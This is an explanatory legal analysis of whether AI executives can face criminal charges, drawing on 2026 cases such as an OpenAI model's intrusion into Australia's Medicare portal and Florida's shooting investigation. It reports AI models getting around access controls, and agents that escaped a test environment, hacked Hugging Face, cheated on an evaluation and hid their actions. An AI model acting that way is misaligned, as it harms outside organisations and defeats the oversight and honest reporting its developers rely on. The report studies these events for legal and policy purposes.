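# Personal criminal liability for AI executives, and its limits as a deterrent when decisions are made abroad

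## What does it mean to hold an AI executive criminally liable, and why does it matter where decisions are made?

Personal criminal liability means that an individual can be prosecuted and punished separately from the company they work for. In artificial intelligence, these individuals are the chief executives and senior managers of developers, the companies that build and train AI systems, and the possible punishments include prison. Interest in criminal penalties grew during 2026, after models under test at several developers broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Many of the largest developers have their headquarters in the United States, but decisions made there can cause harm in almost any country. An intrusion into an Australian government website in June 2026 is a useful case study, partly because it did little damage and partly because the Australian parliament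 has since published much of the correspondence about it.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, was running an experimental model as part of its internal training and evaluation. The company did not intend to release the model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, according to a company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI had given the model research questions like those users might ask. For one, the model had to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, using published statistics.

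After failing to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, the model got around the access controls on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Researchers use this portal, run by the agency Services Australia, to look up aggregate figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The model retrieved internal files and statistics and wrote some files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the tabled emails and text messages in order. They place the intrusion in the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, so both dates appear in press reports.

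OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion when it happened. In July a large group of its agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers store and share code, and OpenAI began searching its earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August; TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email in a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 24 September, Australian time, while attending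 the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

OpenAI then published a written apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

In September, Albanese said his government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. He expected there would "obviously be legal consequences". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, was more careful, saying the government was still working out whether OpenAI had broken any law. In early November, in answer to a question that independent MP Kate Chaney had asked at the October hearings, the police said they had "not received a formal report of crime", had not begun a criminal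 investigation and saw no need for further action "at this stage", according to Information Age. They did not say they had examined the conduct and found it lawful. When reporters later asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

Sources differ on how many Australian sites OpenAI's models affected, mostly because they count different things. OpenAI's September statement covered four organisations: Services Australia, Victoria's health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles said that activity at the last three had been "entirely normal" and had touched only public information. But OpenAI said that its model obtained configuration data and logs from the New South Wales bureau, and that it was unclear how much of the material its agents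 retrieved from the Victorian department should have been accessible. A Reuters report in TimesLIVE put the number of breached government websites at "at least four". On 2 October, OpenAI disclosed that a model had obtained unpublished fire statistics from the New South Wales parks service. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, a reprint of an ABC News report, describes this as the second agency hacked, although it was the fifth that OpenAI had named. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a sixth site, a figure that deserves some caution. The Medicare portal intrusion is the one that both OpenAI and the government acknowledge without qualification.

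### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Criminal liability differs from civil liability in who brings the case, the standard of proof and what a court can order. In a civil case, a person, company or public authority typically seeks compensation, a financial penalty or an order to stop doing something, and usually has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes. In Australia and the United States, it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the sentence may include prison.

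American states have used both civil and criminal law against OpenAI. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit accusing the company of developing a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures. Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that such an investigation may never lead to charges.

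Most serious offences have two parts. The guilty act (in legal Latin, *actus reus*) is the conduct that the law forbids, such as gaining unauthorised access to a computer. The fault element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that the offence requires, and legal systems grade it:

- Intention: the accused meant to do the act or bring about the result.
- Knowledge: the accused was aware of the relevant facts.
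- Recklessness: the accused saw a substantial risk and went ahead without good reason.
- Negligence: the accused fell short of the care that a reasonable person would have taken, even without noticing the risk. Serious offences usually require a gross shortfall.

Some regulatory offences have no fault element. Legislators often soften these with a due-diligence defence for an accused who can show they took reasonable precautions.

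Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the AI institute of the University of New South Wales, which has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, told Reuters, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." That is a fair comment on the seriousness of the conduct, but a human hacker both commits the act and bears the fault. In the Medicare case, the model gained access, and no court can convict a model. People at OpenAI trained and tested it with a route to the internet. A prosecutor would have to treat the decision to do so as the guilty act, or persuade a court to attribute the model's conduct to the people who ran it. Either way, the prosecutor would also have to prove what those people knew or ought to have known.

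OpenAI's wording is relevant to whether there was a guilty act. In September the company wrote that its models had accessed Australian sites "in ways they were not authorised to", which comes close to conceding one element of a computer-intrusion offence. In October Kwon used the phrase "in ways they were not directed to", which describes OpenAI's instructions to its models but does not address whether the website's owner had given permission.

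Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". If true, this answers an allegation of intention, but not one of recklessness or negligence, which depends on whether the people in charge saw the risk or should have seen it. The Medicare intrusion in June came some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody at OpenAI could have taken the later attack as a warning. A manager who approved a similar run in October would have had that warning, and would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable. Tony Burke, the Australian minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, seems to have had this kind of defence in mind in November, when the government announced plans to update the criminal law. In his view, it should never be possible to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

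A company is a legal person and can commit offences in its own right, but it cannot go to prison, and its conviction does not make its chief executive guilty. To convict an individual, prosecutors normally have to show that they ordered the offence, took part in it or assisted it, or failed in a duty the law placed on them. In the Medicare case, prosecutors would need to establish who approved the run, who decided what the model could connect to, who read the security team's findings in August and who chose the public inbox. Much of the Australian debate did not address individual liability. The experts who called for a prosecution wanted to see the company in court, and the police statement concerned OpenAI and did not name any individual.

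In June 2026 Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they "knowingly released an unsafe product". The state's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation in April into ChatGPT's role in a mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) describes that investigation as one into the company. Altman therefore faces a civil claim in his own name, but this evidence does not show that Florida has placed him under criminal investigation.

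### The decisions at stake

Executives seldom work on models directly, so any offences they commit will mostly come from their decisions about what other people may build, test and disclose.

Releasing a model to the public is the most familiar of these, and it is the subject of Florida's lawsuit. But the Medicare model was never released, so an offence that applied only to released products would not have covered it. The decision that mattered in June was to let a model with reduced safeguards work on the open internet. OpenAI has ordinary reasons for doing this, since it wants its models to find and interpret public information, which they cannot learn to do in complete isolation. A court would have to decide whether the precautions matched the risk, which is harder than deciding whether anyone should have run the test.

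Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that sounds if they use the internet in ways they should not, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A prosecutor could present this as evidence that the company could have had such monitoring in June. The defence would reply that hindsight makes every missing precaution look obvious, and that a sensible firm adds protections after an accident whether or not it was at fault. Which argument prevails would depend on internal records showing whether staff had asked for the monitoring earlier, what it would have cost, and who turned them down.

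Delay in reporting is different because people plainly knew something and chose how to respond. At least 29 days passed between the security team's record of the intrusion and the email to Services Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later said that staff had seen the matter as technical and had looked for technical counterparts to contact. He accepted that this was not good enough.

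Yet the delay, which angered Australian ministers most, may not have been an offence, even though it involved clear human knowledge. A failure to act is generally criminal only where the law imposes a duty to act, and Kwon described OpenAI's disclosures as "voluntary actions". Reuters reported that Australia's planned AI rules may require companies to report when their products breach other people's security, modelled on an existing requirement for firms to disclose intrusions within 72 hours. If such a duty still needs to be enacted, it probably did not bind OpenAI in August. The intrusion itself looks much more like a forbidden act, but it is doubtful whether any person was at fault for it.

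The content of a report can matter as much as its date. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a statement eighteen days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It may simply have found more as it investigated. But if a law required prompt and accurate notice, a prosecutor would want to know who knew what on 10 September.

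### Writing a law and making an arrest

OpenAI's managers presumably took all of these decisions in the United States. At home, a state can normally both decide what conduct is criminal and take custody of the accused. Its parliament can also create an extraterritorial offence, which applies to conduct outside the country's territory, and international law allows this on several grounds, including harm felt at home. But the state's power to take custody, whether by arrest, surrender or extradition (the formal handover of a suspect from one state to another), stops at the border. The Australian parliament could make a decision taken in San Francisco a crime under Australian law, but Australian police could not go there and arrest the person who took it. They would need the American authorities to act for them, or they would have to wait for the person to travel.

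The parliamentary inquiry faced a mild version of the same limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Altman declined to appear and Kwon flew in from the United States in his place. Nobody has accused Kwon of an offence. But Australian police have powers of arrest in Australia and not in California, so an executive who feared prosecution would have one more reason to send a deputy or a written statement.

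Custody matters because the deterrent effect of a punishment depends on its likelihood as well as its severity. The expected sanction is the size of the punishment multiplied by the probability of suffering it. Suppose an offence carries ten years in prison and an executive abroad has a one in a hundred chance of serving them. The expected sanction is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Doubling the sentence would add another five weeks. Raising the chance of custody to one in ten, with the sentence unchanged, would increase the expected sanction to a year. A legislature can double a sentence by amending a statute, but the chance of custody depends largely on other governments and on where the executive travels.

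Australia never tested any of this in the Medicare case, because the police had received no formal report of a crime. The case leaves open whether personal criminal liability for AI executives is desirable at all, even when the executive, the company and the harm are in one country. Whether it works across a border is a separate question. A government might conclude that executives within its reach should face prison for certain decisions, and still find that the same law has little effect on the people who make those decisions in San Francisco.

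## What could an executive be charged with under existing law?

A prosecutor who wanted to charge an AI executive today would have to use offences developed for other purposes. Computer-misuse law is the obvious place to start, because the best-known incidents of 2026 were intrusions. The prosecutor could consider manslaughter if someone died, or complicity if a user committed a crime with a model's help. American prosecutors can also draw on a doctrine from food and drug law under which an officer may be guilty of an offence they knew nothing about.

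### Computer misuse and the attack on Hugging Face

The main federal law against hacking in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its most basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Maximum sentences under the Act range from one year to twenty, according to an opinion piece by Les Leopold in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. The Act also covers a developer who recklessly causes damage, but only if the developer accessed the computer intentionally.

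In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation of its agents, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, adds that they attacked at least one other company, and that they were trying to cheat on the evaluation and hide what they had done. About 700 agents took part. Slabe argues that no existing offence squarely fits what happened.

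Prosecutors would struggle to find a person who intended the access. People at OpenAI presumably wanted the agents to hack something, since they were testing that ability, but their intended targets were inside the test environment. If a manager had instructed the agents to break into Hugging Face, the prosecution would be straightforward. Criminal law has long treated someone who acts through an "innocent agent", such as a young child, as the person who committed the crime, and a court could treat someone who acts through software the same way.

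The gap in the law therefore concerns access that no human wanted. The lawyer Blaine Hattie, quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called AI agents "a poor fit" for the equivalent Australian offence. A prosecutor would have to prove what the person who deployed the agent intended or knew, even if the agent acted in ways that person had not directed or foreseen. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how an AI system's autonomy helps defendants by making it harder to show that the people behind it intended or foresaw the result.

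A prosecutor's best answer would probably be wilful blindness. American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if that person believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. California's civil suit over the attack alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In a criminal trial, which of the two happened could decide the case. An employee who saw evidence of an escape and chose not to look further might count as wilfully blind, while one who overlooked it was at most negligent. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but it is less clear that it can replace the intention that the basic offence requires.

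California's other allegations would not prove that a manager knew about the intrusion either. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and says OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Those claims may be enough for a public nuisance case, in which the state seeks court orders and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. But a manager can know that a safeguard is missing without knowing that agents are inside another company's servers. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a criminal court, that argument could help or hurt the defense, since it suggests both that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors and that the risk was well known.

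Arizona's criminal investigation into rogue agents in banks may avoid some of this difficulty. The state's attorney general said her office was looking at whether anyone was violating state law on an ongoing basis, NDTV reported. If a company learned that its agents were inside a bank's systems and left them running, its managers could not claim surprise.

Under a California law, AB 316, a developer sued over harm from its AI cannot argue in its defence that the system acted autonomously, although it can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Extending that rule to criminal cases would achieve little, because prosecutors would still lack proof of intention.

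### Manslaughter

A prosecutor could charge an executive with manslaughter without alleging an intent to kill, by relying on recklessness or gross negligence. In England, for example, gross negligence manslaughter requires proof that the accused owed the victim a duty of care, breached it and so caused the death, and that the breach was bad enough to count as criminal. American states define their offences differently, but they generally punish reckless killings, and many also punish some criminally negligent ones.

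Even civil law has not settled whether a developer owes any duty to people whom a user attacks. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In one of those cases, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In November, it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A criminal court would probably hesitate to impose a duty on an individual manager that civil courts had not yet recognised for the company.

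The fault element is also hard to prove. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, discusses two cases in which prosecutors considered a manufacturer's responsibility for deaths. In Indiana, they charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people. They argued that the company's executives had known of the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted. In 2019 Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, finding "no basis for criminal liability". The backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service at the time, later faced charges and pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not charge an executive in either case.

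Just Security contrasts these with the case of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two dogs killed a neighbour. Knoller had received repeated warnings about the dogs, which had been out of control or threatened people and other animals about 30 times. She admitted she lacked the strength to control them, yet she walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building. The jury convicted her of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. On appeal, California's Supreme Court held that the murder charge required her to be aware that her conduct endangered another person's life. Just Security infers that a developer could be at risk if it received repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious danger and chose not to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards.

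AI companies are receiving more warnings of this kind. On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others about the use of chatbots to plan shootings. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reports that they asked for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms, and complained that OpenAI had no mandatory policy of alerting police to users who indicate a plan to harm others. If a shooting followed another such conversation, a prosecutor could present the letter to a jury, but would still have to show that a particular executive knew of the warning, had the authority to act on it and decided not to. The letter is also much less specific than what Knoller knew about her two dogs, because it concerns chatbots in general.

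Causation is a further problem when a user carries out the killing. Courts have traditionally held that another adult's free and deliberate act breaks the chain between the accused's conduct and the death. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, because the other man had freely chosen to inject himself. The same reasoning could protect an executive whose company's chatbot advised a gunman, since the gunman also freely chose to shoot.

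American courts are sometimes more willing to impose liability despite that choice if it was foreseeable. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter over a school shooting by their teenage son, who had used a gun his father bought. But the Crumbleys had seen signs of their son's distress, whereas an AI executive will usually know nothing about the individual user.

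Causation would be easier to prove if no user were involved. Suppose that AI agents being tested disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died. No other person's free choice would come between the developer's decision to run the test and the death, so the main dispute would be whether the managers foresaw, or should have foreseen, a danger to life. Executives may therefore be more exposed to manslaughter charges over tests of autonomous agents than over customers' use of a chatbot.

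### Complicity in a user's crime

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI rests on a theory of complicity. Attorney General James Uthmeier opened it after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, whom the state accuses of killing two people at Florida State University. Uthmeier said Ikner had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would encounter the most people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

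In Florida, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who carries it out. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

That comparison leaves out the fault element, because complicity generally requires an intention to help the crime succeed. A person who told Ikner when the campus was busiest would not be guilty of murder merely because the answer helped him. ChatGPT cannot legally have that intention, so prosecutors would need to show that somebody at OpenAI had it.

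English law has the same gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow after telling a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot had called his plan "very wise". English courts have accepted a few approving words as enough encouragement, and Krook thinks a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on the liability of the company behind it.

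Florida's subpoenas suggest where its prosecutors are looking for evidence of intent. The prosecutors asked OpenAI for its policies and training materials on users' threats and on cooperation with the police, covering March 2024 to April 2026. They also asked for charts naming its executives and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. In September, Uthmeier said investigators were examining what executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour, what they intended by certain design choices and how involved they were in conduct that allegedly contributed to crimes, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*.

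Even if Florida meant to charge OpenAI alone, prosecutors would need to establish what executives knew, because a company can only know or intend something through its people. Seeking that evidence therefore doesn't show that the state plans to charge an executive, though the same emails and testimony could later support a case against an individual. In its separate civil suit, Florida asked the court in late September for an injunction against Altman and the company, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*.

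Prosecutors have won convictions against executives over their users' crimes. In 2018 the US Department of Justice charged seven people involved in running Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements. Two officers, including the chief executive, pleaded guilty, and three others were later convicted at trial. According to Just Security, prosecutors alleged that Backpage had removed explicit wording from advertisements, coached advertisers on getting past its moderators and limited its reports of child exploitation.

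By contrast, a case against the delivery company FedEx failed. Prosecutors charged it in 2014 with conspiring to distribute drugs for illegal online pharmacies, and alleged that it had continued to ship their packages despite repeated official warnings. They dropped the charges four days into the trial, after the judge expressed doubt that they could prove FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally.

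Just Security attributes the difference to how closely each company assisted the crimes, whether its help went mainly to criminals, and whether it had shaped its business around them. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and on the known facts OpenAI's position is much closer to FedEx's than to Backpage's. Uthmeier has said that the conversation should have raised a red flag, but that alleges a failure to notice, which falls well short of intending to help. The case would be very different if documents showed that managers had deliberately kept the model willing to help plan attacks.

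Federal prosecutors have signalled some caution. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about cryptocurrency, and his remarks do not bind state prosecutors such as Florida's.

In September Uthmeier said the investigation was continuing and that he expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week. At the same event he proposed new criminal penalties for companies, which may mean he is not confident existing law will be enough. News outlets do not appear to have reported any charges since then.

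### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors don't have to prove that an executive knew about an offence or took part in it. The doctrine applies to certain regulatory offences, mostly concerning public health and safety. An officer is guilty if the company committed the offence and the officer had the power to prevent or correct it.

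The doctrine comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich managed a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. The company shipped drugs that were mislabelled and, in one case, below the required strength. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich, who received a fine and probation. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4. It reasoned that consumers could not check the safety of drugs for themselves, and that Congress had chosen to place the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

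*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this reasoning to the head of a much larger organisation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and then in its Baltimore warehouse, and wrote to Park. He said he had delegated the matter to subordinates he trusted. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial, where the jury convicted him on five counts. He was fined $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict and said that officers had a duty to look for and correct violations, and to put measures in place to prevent them.

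The court also recognised a defence for an officer who was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. The accused must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld prison terms for two executives who had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible officers. Austin DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa egg producer, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company sold eggs contaminated with salmonella, and health officials estimated that about 56,000 people fell ill. Prosecutors acknowledged finding no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated, but the sentencing judge concluded that both knew or should have known of the risks from insanitary conditions. Each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The appeals court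 ruled two to one that the men were being punished for their own failure to prevent the violation. One judge in the majority stressed that they had been negligent, while the dissenting judge thought that prison required proof of a guilty mind.

An AI executive charged in this way might argue that they were powerless because nobody can yet guarantee how an advanced model will behave. In *Park* the Supreme Court said that the law did not require what was "objectively impossible". But a prosecutor could reply that the executive could have cancelled the test, delayed the release or cut off the model's internet access. The model's unpredictability would be a weak excuse for someone who knew about it and had the authority to stop the activity. The defence would be more plausible for a safety manager who had asked for a delay and been overruled.

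The larger obstacle is that the doctrine requires an underlying offence. Dotterweich, Park and the DeCosters were guilty because federal law already made it a crime to ship adulterated or mislabelled drugs, or to let food become contaminated, regardless of what the people in charge knew. No comparable general offence covers running an unsafe test or releasing an unsafe model. California's and New York's laws on the most capable models rely on civil penalties. The doctrine would not help a prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act either, because that Act requires intent, which an officer's position does not establish.

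American regulators treat certain AI diagnostic software as a medical device, and the law used against Park also covers defective and mislabelled devices. An executive who sold defective or mislabelled diagnostic software could already be prosecuted without proof that they knew of the problem. Prosecutors would probably need proof of knowledge to charge the head of a company whose experimental agents broke into a hospital's network.

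Even under a suitable offence, sentences might be short. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. A legislature that wanted long prison terms for AI executives would probably have to require proof of fault, which would bring back much of the difficulty the doctrine avoids.

### Counting an AI's conduct as the company's

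Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, has proposed a way to close the intent gap for companies. American law generally holds a company criminally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The reasons for this rule are that the company controls its employees and benefits from their work, and Diamantis argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that these reasons apply to its algorithms too. If courts or legislators accepted this, an AI's conduct could count as the company's own.

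An intentional offence would still require a state of mind. Diamantis (2019) suggests, without claiming that software has a mind, that a company using algorithms in employees' roles should be treated as having the same mental states as one whose employees behaved in the same way. His argument in *The Extended Corporate Mind* takes the philosophical theory that a person's mind can extend to tools that assist thought, such as a calculator, and applies it to the algorithms a company relies on.

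In the Hugging Face case, a court following this approach would ask what it would infer if a company's employees had used stolen credentials to break into another firm, and it might well infer intention. OpenAI could argue that the agents had acted outside their assigned role, and that cheating on an evaluation did not benefit a company that wanted accurate results. Prosecutors could answer that the agents were working on a task OpenAI had given them. American courts have convicted companies for the acts of employees who broke explicit instructions, so the argument about the agents' role might not help OpenAI much. It is harder to predict how a court would rule on the argument about benefit.

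Slabe objects that the proposal ignores a company's precautions, since a careful developer would be as guilty as a careless one if its AI did the same thing. Under the proposal, the court would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which Slabe expects could be difficult and expensive to prove.

A more basic objection, for personal liability, is that Diamantis's proposal addresses only whether the company is guilty. OpenAI might be convicted of hacking Hugging Face, but to convict one of its managers, a prosecutor would still have to prove that manager's own role in the offence and state of mind.

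Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts try to trace responsibility back to people by examining an AI system's goal-directed behaviour, its capacity to predict outcomes and its safety design, and by mapping how developers, deployers and users contributed to the harm. The safety design could be useful evidence against an individual if records showed who had approved it and what warnings they had received. Goal-directed behaviour is weaker evidence, because a system can pursue a goal that nobody at the company wanted it to have. This method might help a prosecutor prove recklessness or negligence, but an offence that requires intention would still require evidence of what the executive meant to happen.

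## What new offences have been proposed or enacted?

Politicians in several countries responded to the incidents of 2026 by proposing new crimes, but most of the proposals would punish companies rather than the people who run them. The Australian government is considering an offence for developers that fail to prevent harm by their models. Florida's attorney general wants criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes. A bill in the US Congress goes further and would allow prison sentences for developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

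European legislators had sought to hold individuals criminally liable earlier. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 created offences for senior managers of online services. Italy's parliament told its government in 2025 to create offences for failing to put AI safety measures in place, and Spain's prime minister promised in early 2026 to make executives of online platforms criminally liable for illegal content. By contrast, the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws on the most capable models rely on fines. The table compares these measures with the model offence that Slabe proposed after the attack on Hugging Face.

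| Measure | Who faces punishment | Trigger | Fault element | Defence | Maximum penalty | Reach abroad | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | People and companies | Developing or deploying superintelligence; breaking a pause on advanced AI | Not in press accounts | Not in press accounts | 20 years in prison | US would seek bans in other countries | Bill announced September 2026 |
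| Online Safety Act 2023 (UK) | Companies and their managers | Defying certain demands or orders from the regulator | For managers: failure to take reasonable steps, or consent, connivance or neglect | Varies by offence | Two years in prison | Foreign services with links to the UK | In force |
| Law 132/2025 (Italy) | People; companies under a parallel regime | Missing or outdated safety measures that create a concrete danger | Intention or negligence | Left to decree | Left to decree | Left to decree | Mandate in force; decree due October 2026 |
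| Spanish platform plan | Platform executives | Failing to remove illegal or hateful content | Open | Open | Open | Open | Announced February 2026 |
| Failure-to-prevent offence (Australia) | Company | Harmful conduct by a model the company developed | Failure to take reasonable steps | Open | Open | Open | Under consideration; AI bill due 2027 |
| Offence of egregious non-compliance (Australia) | Open | Serious breach of AI safety rules | Open | Open | Open | Open | Under consideration; AI bill due 2027 |
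| Florida proposal | Company | A chatbot's involvement in a crime | Open | Open | Fines, payments to victims, suspension of business | Open | Early drafting |
| Slabe's model offence | Company | Harm by an AI system above a set threshold | None for the prosecution to prove | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | Left to legislature | Left to legislature | Academic proposal |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider of the model | Breach of the Act's duties | Intention or negligence | No separate defence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Providers anywhere that sell into the EU | In force |
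| California and New York laws | Large developers | Breach of safety and reporting duties | Generally none | Limited | $1 million per violation; in New York $3 million for repeats | Developers active in the state | California in force; New York from January 2027 |

### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026 Australian ministers released 18 recommendations from their review of the Medicare intrusion and accepted all of them. One told government agencies to "consider options to reform the criminal law to improve AI safety", Information Age reported. Accepting it committed the government only to considering new offences, not to creating them. Some press coverage missed this distinction, including *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026), which said the review had recommended creating a new offence. Albanese spoke of "consideration of reforming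 criminal law in cases of serious misconduct", according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

The recommendations describe two possible offences. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, a company would be guilty if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The other would attach criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance", meaning the worst breaches of the AI safety rules that the government plans to introduce in 2027.

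Australia has had a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if an employee, agent or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to stop it. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew of the bribe. But the associate must have committed or planned a crime, which an AI model cannot do, so the government would need a new offence to cover harm caused by a model.

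The new offence might not have covered the Medicare case. Even if OpenAI could reasonably have taken more precautions, prosecutors would still have to show harm. Albanese said the direct implications of the intrusion were minor, and a court might not treat copying some statistics and internal files as harmful enough. Parliament could avoid this problem by defining unauthorised access as a harm in itself.

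An offence of egregious non-compliance would apply whether or not harm occurred. Under the planned duties listed in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and notify the government rapidly of incidents. A company that knew of an intrusion and waited a month to report it could therefore be in breach even if the intruding model had done no damage. The Standard reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, though such a duty is easier to support than criminal penalties for failing to report.

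The government's description of the failure-to-prevent offence mentions only the company. In *Humans or robots* (Taylor, 2026), the lawyer Avinash Singh said that a "company or individual" would be held responsible, but the published wording does not support the claim about individuals. An executive might still be exposed indirectly, because Australian federal law punishes people who intentionally help commit or procure an offence, but prosecutors would again have to prove the executive's own intention. The wording on egregious non-compliance does not identify who would be punished, so it leaves ministers more room to include executives if they want to.

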